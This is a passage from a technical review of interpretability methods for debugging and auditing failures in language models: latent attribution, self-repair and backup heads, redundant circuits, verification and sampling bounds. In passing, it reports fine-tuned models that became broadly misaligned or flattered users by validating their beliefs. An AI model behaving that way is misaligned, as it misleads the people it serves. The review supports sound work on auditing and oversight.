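OpenAI researchers found the toxic persona latent by looking for latents whose activation changed when a model became misaligned. That approach needs a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to choose latents using only the misaligned model. The method uses prompts that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes acceptably, and estimates how much each latent contributed to the bad answer.

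The direct way to measure this would be an ablation. The investigator would set a latent to its average value over many prompts, rerun the model, and record how much the loss on the bad answer rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. But the autoencoders they typically use have about 2 million latents, and each latent would need its own run. They therefore approximate the rise in loss by a straight line, using the slope of the loss at the model's current activations. For latent i at one token of the prompt, the score is

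score_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i).

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in a. The second factor is the latent's difference from its average, and the minus sign is there because the ablation would remove that difference. They average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and average the result over many pairs of answers.

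Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast attribution with methods that use the gradient alone, which find latents that could cause an answer if something activated them. Attribution finds latents that did cause the answer, because a latent scores highly only if it is also unusually active on that prompt. For the same reason, they recommend scoring answers that the model itself produced rather than text someone else wrote.

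Two invented latents show the difference.

| Latent | Gradient along its direction | Departure from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Returning the active latent to its average would raise the loss by 1.5, which cuts the bad answer's probability to about 22% of what it was. Doing the same to the idle latent would change nothing. But if a different prompt raised each latent by one unit, the idle latent would make the bad answer about 7.4 times as likely and the active latent about 1.6 times, assuming the slopes stayed the same. Someone debugging this answer should start with the active latent, but an auditor may care more about the idle one because a small change in input could have a large effect through it.

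The score can also be negative. A latent with a gradient of +0.5 and a departure of 3 scores −1.5, which means it made the bad answer less likely. An investigator who looks only at the highest scores will miss both this latent and the idle one.

A latent can score zero and still be important. One that is equally active on every prompt never departs from its average, so it scores zero even if the answer depends on it. The straight-line approximation also fails when the slope changes between the current activation and the average. If a latent is so active that a little more or less makes no difference, its gradient is near zero, but removing it completely might still prevent the answer.

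Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two failures. One model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they compared 35 pairs of its aligned and misaligned answers. The other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs for it. For each failure, they took the 100 latents with the highest scores and steered with each one, either suppressing it in the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate model that behaved well. Compared with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models, more of these latents changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

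The same latent ranked first in both cases. It is most active on emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive and extreme text, so it was named the "provocative" latent. Of all the selected latents, it also had the strongest steering effect towards each failure, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Like other steering results, these are better evidence of what the latents could cause than of what they did. Suppressing a latent in the misbehaving model comes closer to showing what it did. The most direct check would be to ablate high-scoring latents exactly and compare the rise in loss with the score.

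### When another component takes over

A gradient method can at least detect an idle latent with a steep gradient. But some components seem to matter only after another component has been removed, and researchers first noticed them because ablations did less damage than expected. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that recalled facts in response to 1,209 prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of each later layer, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's original answer.

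When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, the direct effect of a later attention layer often increased. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied showed the effect without such training.

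McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible for the output, or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern the causes of particular events, may help. Mueller identifies this compensation, called the Hydra effect, as a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In ordinary speech, we would say that only the first caused the effect.

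The responsibility score from the car-crash study doesn't distinguish components that produced the failure from those that were idle. Suppose a main component produces the failure, and a backup would produce it if the main component were missing. Preventing the failure requires removing both, so each scores 1/2, even though the backup did nothing in the run under investigation. The score is still useful for planning a repair.

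Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair by ablating single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in many of the later heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that the model did better without the head.

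Part of this repair came from rescaling, without any component taking over. Before the final step, a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head stops both, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

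They also ask whether a head with a large direct effect but perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. That depends on the standard. Removing the head alone wouldn't stop the failure, so by itself it doesn't meet the debugger's repair standard. But a scientist explaining how the intact network produced the answer would still have to include it.

#### Finding a backup before it is needed

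Testing the intact network may not reveal a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect under single ablation as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once with them removed, and count the candidate as a backup if the effect is larger with them removed.

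The researchers tested their method on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. Removing the three main name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also held the eight known backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so changes in those heads had compensated for part of the removal. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the investigator has to know the main components first.

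In this case, however, the backups could be partly detected without removing any heads. A method that looks for heads that are active together ranked them correctly 93% of the time, although the heads it selected matched the backups' causal role less well. Outside this well-studied circuit, the scores of Gong and colleagues also agreed only weakly with measured repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged 0.12.

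### Compensation without a switch

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a compensating component was responding to the main one all along, rather than switching on when the main one failed, as the word "backup" suggests. On this account, its response is a fixed coefficient of the trained network, and an ablation changes only the signal that the coefficient multiplies.

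The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The study measured support for the correct verdict by the margin between the logits for the right and wrong answers. In each model, it identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly supported the verdict. Giving the core the activation it had on the partner statement reduced the total effect by 52.7% to 56.6%, which is the basis for the claim that the core carries about half of the effect. However, this swap reverses the core's signal. If the response is roughly linear, neutralising the signal would reduce the effect by only about half as much.

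They put every intervention on the core on one scale, which they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core is unchanged. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint of its values on the two statements, so it carries no signal about which is true, and at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement. At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later direction by swapping that direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how much of the margin disappeared. A positive E means that the direction supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their law is

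E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the fixed coefficient that links it to the core. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. If γ is negative, its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

They give the fitted values for one counterweight in each model. Averaged over true and false statements, these predict the following contributions, in logits.

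| Model | Core intact (λ = 1) | Core neutral (λ = 0) | Core reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

All four directions oppose the verdict in the intact model, and they still oppose it, but more weakly, when the core is neutral. An investigator who neutralised the core would therefore see the margin fall by less than expected and might wrongly conclude that another component had taken over. Reversing the core makes the Gemma counterweight clearly support the verdict. The Qwen counterweight supported it only when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core well beyond its reversed value.

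Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the directions don't act like switches, which would stay at their resting values until the core's signal fell far enough. It is weaker evidence that the relationship is a straight line, because a slight curve predicted the same points better.

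#### How much of self-repair the law explains

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that come after the core followed the law, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of these seven as backups. The steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, belonged to a head that lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict.

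"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for some of these heads. A negative slope means that a head's contribution rises when the core weakens, but the head may have been helping already. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the main heads were removed. Unlike the four directions in the table, these heads had a modest positive effect that then grew. An investigator deciding whether to name a component therefore needs to know its contribution in the original run as well as its slope.

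Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair came from components reducing their opposition. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads that suppress the leading name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, all the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and most of the rest came from the final rescaling. The 0.51 isn't proof that any component switched on, since other counterweights may have contributed to it. But Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have not ruled out that a component with almost no link to the core could activate only after an ablation. The evidence so far supports the view that a standing response explains a good part of self-repair, though probably not all of it.

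The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia model they tested (410 million parameters) repaired all of about 0.5 logits of damage, while the largest (12 billion) was still left with 0.38 logits of damage. A single ablation therefore understates a component's role less in the larger model, at least on this task.

### What each standard should do with them

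| Standard | Idle component that could produce the failure | Counterweight that opposed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Name it only if the failure survives without it being treated | Keep it, and consider strengthening it |
| Audit | Name it if anything within the claim could activate it | Name it as something the assurance depends on |
| Science | Name it if the mechanism is meant to predict interventions | Name it, with its sign and strength |

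Whether an auditor should name an idle component depends on what the claim covers. Suppose a backup activates only when someone ablates the main component, and no input can activate it otherwise. If the claim is about the intact model with fixed weights, the backup can't produce the failure on any input the claim covers, and the auditor can leave it out. If the developer plans to repair the model by removing the main component, the claim has to cover the repaired model, and the auditor should list the backup. The auditor also can't assume that a component is idle everywhere because it was idle on one set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda report that some backup name mover heads move names when the model reads more general text.

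Counterweights matter to a debugger even though they are not to blame. Suppose a main component contributes 4 to a failure score, a counterweight contributes −1.5, and the network fails whenever the total is above 1. The total is 2.5, so the network fails. A debugger who halves the main component's signal expects the total to drop by 2, to 0.5. But if the counterweight responds in proportion to that signal, its contribution also halves, to −0.75, so the total is 1.25 and the network still fails.

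Pushing the main component harder may bring diminishing returns, because some counterweights begin to support the original behaviour. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed Gemma's core further in four equal steps, the margin on true statements fell by 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and 0.54. The counterweights' reversal may explain part of this slowdown, though the network's response also levels off for other reasons at such extreme values.

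Sometimes a good repair is to strengthen a component that opposed the failure, as OpenAI did with the assistant persona latent in GPT-4o. An auditor should want to know about such a latent because fine-tuning can weaken it, and an assurance that relies on it holds only while it stays strong.

Common measures of circuit quality can discourage investigators from looking for opponents. Mueller and colleagues score how closely circuits of different sizes match the full model, to reward finding components that affect a behaviour in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that this score may be useful for explaining everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including an undesirable one. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that when a method correctly detects strong opponents,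 it includes them in its circuits, which makes the circuits perform worse than the full model and lowers the method's rating. An investigator who wants to know what was restraining a failure should therefore report opponents separately instead of relying on this score.

### The cost of naming too many

If every component that could affect a failure were named, the list could become useless. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ahmad and colleagues counted 6,310 directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, but the core they identified has only two neurons. A list of all 6,310 would make it hard to find the two that matter most for debugging.

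Naming every component that changes after an ablation has the same problem. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a model's last layer shift slightly when a head is removed, and that most of these changes cancel out. Real backups can also be numerous. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, one head accounted for 90% of the positive response to damage that Gupta and colleagues measured, while in the model with 12 billion it took 34 heads. The response of those 34 heads mattered, since preventing it increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, but a debugger who removed them all as a precaution would risk breaking whatever else they do.

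Steering makes it especially easy to name too many components, because even randomly chosen latents can shift a model's behaviour somewhat. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore show the typical range of effects from random latents alongside their results. If an idle latent's effect falls within that range, there is no more reason to name it than thousands of others. Even a latent with a larger effect is of little use to an auditor until someone finds an input or a change to the model that activates it, because that trigger is what the auditor would test for and the developer would guard against.

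## Can an auditor show that no other component could produce the failure?

In a very small network, an auditor can check every set of components to determine whether another one could produce the failure. In somewhat larger networks, formal proofs can support part of the claim that no other could. No available method does the same for a language model, where one set of components can pass the usual tests while an almost entirely different set performs the same behaviour.

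### Two subgraphs for one task

The clearest example uses GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for subgraphs that can do the task alone while all the model's other connections carry zero. (This is not the Chen team that studied AND and OR gates.) Each such subgraph is a route to the behaviour, and its components are connections, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,500.

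The search gives each connection e an adjustable score l_e, which a function σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. The higher this number, the more likely the search is to keep the connection. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The first term is low when the subgraph answers correctly, the second when it has few connections, and the third when the rest of the model does badly without it. The last term is new:

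L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ over e in R of σ(l_e),

where E is the set of all connections and R is a subgraph from an earlier run. Reusing a connection from R now has a cost, which pushes the search towards connections it has not used before.

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

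A and B share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. An auditor who only repeated the search without the penalty might have taken that overlap as a sign of a common core. On grammar and code-completion tasks, the penalised search also found pairs of accurate subgraphs, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

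How much A and B disagree depends on what counts as a component. If we compare the heads and other parts that the connections join, A and B overlap by 64.2%. But each subgraph touches around 70% of those parts, so much of this overlap is unavoidable, and a list of the parts in either subgraph would cover most of the model.

It also depends on how narrowly the investigator defines the behaviour. With a different search method, Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, and the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Auditors often care about one specific bad output, which is a similarly narrow target.

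### What the removal test leaves open

Both subgraphs pass the removal test. The task is a choice between two names, so a model that gets 46% right is doing slightly worse than guessing. But removing A doesn't show that B can't do the task, because removing A also removes the 96 connections they share, which leaves B incomplete.

In a monotone network, where extra components never stop a behaviour, passing the removal test would show that every route shares at least one connection with A. This would not show that A is the only route, but it would meet the audit standard, which requires only that no route lies entirely outside A. B does not violate this standard because it shares at least one connection with A.

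Real networks may not be monotone, in which case the test can't support even this weaker conclusion. In the exclusive-or example from Hadad and colleagues, deleting the first part stopped the behaviour, although two other parts could still have produced it if another two had not cancelled their effect.

Passing the test is also weak evidence for A and B, because Chen and colleagues found them with a search that was trained to pass it. The term L_complete rewards the search for choosing subgraphs that the rest of the model can't do without.

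### Three connections that matter only together

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search 20 times. The subgraphs had 929 connections on average and got 99.6% of the answers right, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Three of these 11 together do the task on their own with 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head in layer 10, and then to the output.

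| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The first removal has already broken the chain, so the large drop after a second removal must come from other paths that use the same connections.

The table also explains much of the removal test's result. All 20 subgraphs contain the three connections, so removing any one of the subgraphs wrecks the model's performance, whatever the other 900 or so connections do.

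Chen and colleagues split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, searched each group separately, and found sparse subgraphs for both that worked well without any of the three. The three had looked indispensable before the split, because deleting them from the subgraphs already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that was not allowed to use them could not reach 80%.

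This makes the audit standard harder to meet. A route can be dangerous without working on every prompt, and a search for routes that perform the whole task could miss routes that perform only part of it. An auditor who makes a claim about every input in a class has to rule out these partial routes too.

### Does the model use the routes that a search finds?

An optimiser that can switch 32,500 connections on or off might assemble a subgraph that does the task in a way the intact model never does. Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs are already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond when another head is removed. Their evidence is that each subgraph works alone and that the model fails without it. But the first test sets everything else to zero, which never happens in ordinary use, and the second has the weaknesses already described.

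The three-connection chain is a good reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues found that its attention head lowers the correct name's score in the intact model. In the chain, this head receives the content of each word but no information about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention evenly and suppresses each name according to how often it occurs. The wrong name occurs twice and the right one once, so the right one is suppressed less and scores higher. If so, the chain gets the answer by counting names, which differs from the method Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

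Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that different subgraphs should be able to do the same task. A network has very many subsets of s components. If these subsets outnumber the distinguishable outputs, at least two must produce nearly the same output. If they outnumber them by enough, two such subsets must also have little overlap. The answer stays the same if the model prefers it by a margin more than twice the largest change in any logit.

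The argument assumes that the components' contributions approximately add up, and it leaves out the rescaling steps in a real transformer. The counting shows only that the two subsets behave like each other, so the argument also has to assume that they behave like the full model.

The counting condition is also hard to meet, because every additional prompt multiplies the number of distinguishable outputs. The proof treats each head and each MLP layer as a single component, which gives GPT-2 small 156 components and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of any one size. Even if each measurement had only two distinguishable results, 156 measurements would break the condition. The theorem therefore plausibly explains the experimental result but doesn't guarantee it in GPT-2 small. It also somewhat supports the sceptic, since subsets that match because there are so many of them need not be mechanisms that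 training produced.

If a subgraph works only when everything else is set to zero, an auditor can treat it like any other idle component. It matters if the developer plans to prune the model or remove parts of it.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Listing every possible circuit avoids the worry that an optimiser has created a solution of its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive or of two inputs. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. These should not be counted as 85 separate mechanisms, because the circuits did not have to be minimal and some may contain others.

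The next step was to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. One interpretation might be that the network checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another might be that it checks separately for the inputs 1,0 and 0,1.

Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms in the intact network by swapping the values of intermediate steps between runs. Both matched the network's behaviour perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons. The objection to isolated subgraphs applies less directly here, because the rest of the network was running. But Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over whether such swaps can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control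 the network.

The number of explanations increased steeply with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

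At the smallest of these sizes, an auditor can meet the audit standard by checking every circuit on the list to see whether any avoids the blamed set S. This check is conclusive for the inputs tested. Méloux and colleagues could not check every circuit even in their moderately larger networks, where they skipped the densest circuits because there were too many.

### Why a better algorithm may not help

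For many questions of this kind, there is unlikely to be an efficient alternative to listing every set of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* for multi-layer perceptrons with individual neurons as components. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

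Many of the questions are NP-hard, which means an efficient method for any one of them would also efficiently solve many other problems in scheduling, logic and elsewhere. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

| Question, for a single input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a set of at most u neurons that gives the model's output by itself? | NP-hard |
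| Is there a set of at most k neurons that shares a member with every set of that kind? | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a list H? | Hard in general, manageable if H is short |
| Which set gives the output by itself, and what is one neuron it can't lose? | Efficient |

The second question is equivalent to the audit standard, because if S shares a member with every route, no route lies entirely outside S. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small set of this kind is hard even in shallow networks, and that no efficient method is guaranteed to find one that is even approximately the smallest.

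Questions about all inputs tend to be harder still. An investigator can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it. Checking it on all inputs requires searching for one on which the circuit and the model disagree, and that search can be very large. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often are not faithful elsewhere.

On a small model, an auditor can answer the third question completely for 20 suspect components, because testing the roughly one million combinations to remove is feasible. The auditor needs independent reasons to limit the suspects to those 20. Many search tools discard components one at a time, which is close to the efficient case in the last row. They can return a circuit that works and a component it needs, but the circuit may include many others it doesn't need.

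These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, so they rule out a fast method that always works, but not methods that work on a particular model. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that some of the single-input questions can be translated into logic problems for which good general-purpose solvers exist.

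### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues accept the cost of proof and apply it to small image classifiers. They connect a network and a candidate circuit to the same input and give the pair to a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about every input in a region. Here the region consists of all small changes to the pixels of given images, and the statement is

for every z in the region, |circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ.

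They compared circuits chosen this way with circuits chosen by testing sample inputs.

| Dataset | Size when sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Size when proved | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
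| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are the average number of neurons for MNIST and of image filters for the others. Every proved circuit held throughout its region, but most of the sampled ones did not, so agreement on test inputs was a poor predictor of agreement on nearby inputs. Sampling took less than a second per circuit.

A proof that a circuit matches the network does not show that no other components could. Hadad and colleagues also give a condition under which one test of the remaining components would be enough to show this. A set of components meets the condition if it matches the model on every input in the region, whatever combination of values the other components take from a range that covers everything the region can produce. Adding a component to the set can't spoil the match, because the set already had to work for every value in that component's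 range. The condition is therefore monotone, so if the remaining components together fail it, every subset of them fails too.

They used this condition to search for blocking sets, meaning sets of up to three components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. This search comes closer to meeting the audit standard than anything available for language models. But it rules out only sets that match the model across the whole region, so a set that produces the failure on a single input might remain. It also ignores sets that work only when the other components are inactive. In the exclusive-or example, it would not count the first part as a route, although that part can produce the output alone.

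According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers can now handle networks with around a million parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Language models are far larger than that, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does reach GPT-2 small, but it answers a different question. They run a search many times on random parts of a dataset and keep only the components on which the runs agree. They can then guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

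r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here p is the chance of dropping each example in a run, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. If each run drops 90% of the examples and 95% of the runs must agree, r is 5. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections in the language tasks, with no loss of accuracy. An auditor can use this to show that a finding doesn't depend on a few examples. But if the underlying search always misses the same kind of component, the certified circuit will miss it too.

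### What sampling can support

For larger models, an auditor can bound how often another component produces the failure, rather than show that none ever does. Certified Interventional Fidelity, a method Asiaee proposed in July 2026, gives such bounds for experiments on a network's components. The investigator first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how to sample them at random. The method then computes an interval for the average score. The interval remains valid even if the investigator checks results as they arrive and stops early, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

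It also allows an investigator to concentrate on suspected weaknesses. Each result gets the weight

w = (probability of the intervention under the stated distribution) / (probability under the sampling actually used),

so the average still refers to the original population. In Asiaee's experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for certifying explanations that were already accurate.

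On the indirect-object task, Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 small, ranging from 3 to 13 heads. Each restored about 96% to 97% of the behaviour on average. The method needed 110 runs to certify that the smallest circuit restored at least 90%, and 102 runs to certify the same for the largest. All five certificates can be true together, because showing that one circuit can restore the behaviour doesn't rule out the others.

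The certificates also depend heavily on the stated interventions. Asiaee compressed an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. The compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when the test swapped each retained neuron's value between two runs with probability 0.1, but only 68.9% of the time when the probability was 0.5. An auditor who reported only the first figure would overstate how well the compressed version can replace the original.

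The earlier limit of 0.4%, for 738 trials without a failure, comes from a simple calculation. If an auditor fixes the number of independent trials n in advance and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 3,000 trials, this gives a bound of about 0.1%. The general-purpose bound that Asiaee uses for any score between 0 and 1 would give about 2.5%, so the exact calculation is better for pass-or-fail results. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

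The usefulness of a 0.1% bound depends on what the auditor sampled. Suppose each trial runs a random selection of the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit and checks whether they produce the failure. Under that bound, up to about 3 × 10³² of the 3 × 10³⁵ possible selections could still produce it. Random selection is also unlikely to find routes as specific as those Chen and colleagues found by optimisation.

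A directed search is a better way to look for a counterexample. An auditor could put the overlap penalty on every component in S and see whether the search finds a route elsewhere, much as the animacy experiment searched the remaining connections for a replacement circuit. Any such route would refute the claim. If the search finds none, that is some evidence for the claim, but its strength depends on how reliably the search finds routes that are known to exist. The auditor should therefore test the search first on a model with a planted backup.

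The auditor can also narrow the claim to a single network, such as the repaired model a developer intends to release. The auditor then doesn't need to consider every possible set of components and can run all 3,000 trials on different inputs. The resulting bound describes how often that model fails on inputs drawn in the same way, but doesn't cover users whose requests differ from the sample.

Auditors of the most capable models have to work with less than this. In their October 2026 review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

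## When does a general mechanism miss the failure at hand?

A general mechanism can miss a failure because researchers usually find mechanisms by averaging over many prompts. Averaging favours components that matter a little on every prompt, while a failure may come from a component that matters a lot on only a few. Conversely, a repair can fix a known failure even though the explanation behind it is wrong about the next failure.

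### How averaging hides a rare cause

Most automated methods begin by scoring how much each connection affects the model's answer on each prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual next steps. Researchers average the scores,

average score(e) = (1/n) × Σ over prompts i of score(e, xᵢ),

where e is a connection and x₁ to xₙ are the prompts. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on fresh prompts. This gives one circuit per dataset, whether or not the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

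Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts because of one component, while another component has a small effect on every prompt.

| Component | Effect on the 2% that fail | Effect on the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Shared | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The rare component accounts for the whole failure but ranks below the shared one. Collecting more prompts doesn't fix the ranking, because it only makes the estimate of 0.02 more precise. Checking faithfulness may not fix it either, since a circuit without the rare component could match the model on 98% of prompts. The scientific standard has the same weakness when it limits only the average error.

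A debugger can average over the failing prompts alone, where the rare component scores 1.0 and the shared one 0.1. This works if the failures have the same cause. If ten components each caused a tenth of the failures, each would average 0.1, no higher than the shared component. The debugger therefore has to work out which failures have the same cause.

Circuit research also rarely starts from failures. Rai and colleagues follow common practice and study only tasks that a model does reasonably well, so their circuits mostly describe how the model gets answers right.

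### What the 2024 tests asked

Researchers already had reason to doubt that one small circuit fully explains a task. In 2024, Shi and colleagues applied their three strict tests to six published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalent to the full model | No relevant information left after removal | No redundant connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
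| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small did worst; the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still much more faithful than random circuits, even ones containing 90% of the model.

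The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model one prompt at a time. It requires

|P(the circuit scores higher than the model) − ½| < 0.1

on a random prompt. A circuit that is usually slightly worse than the model and occasionally much better could match its average score and still fail. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real difference.

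All three tests start from a given task and its circuit. They don't check whether different prompts within the task rely on different mechanisms, or whether the same components would appear in the circuit for any task. Researchers studied those questions in 2026.

### One circuit can contain several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues studied two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. They searched for a circuit on each task separately and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the model's connections each time.

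| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

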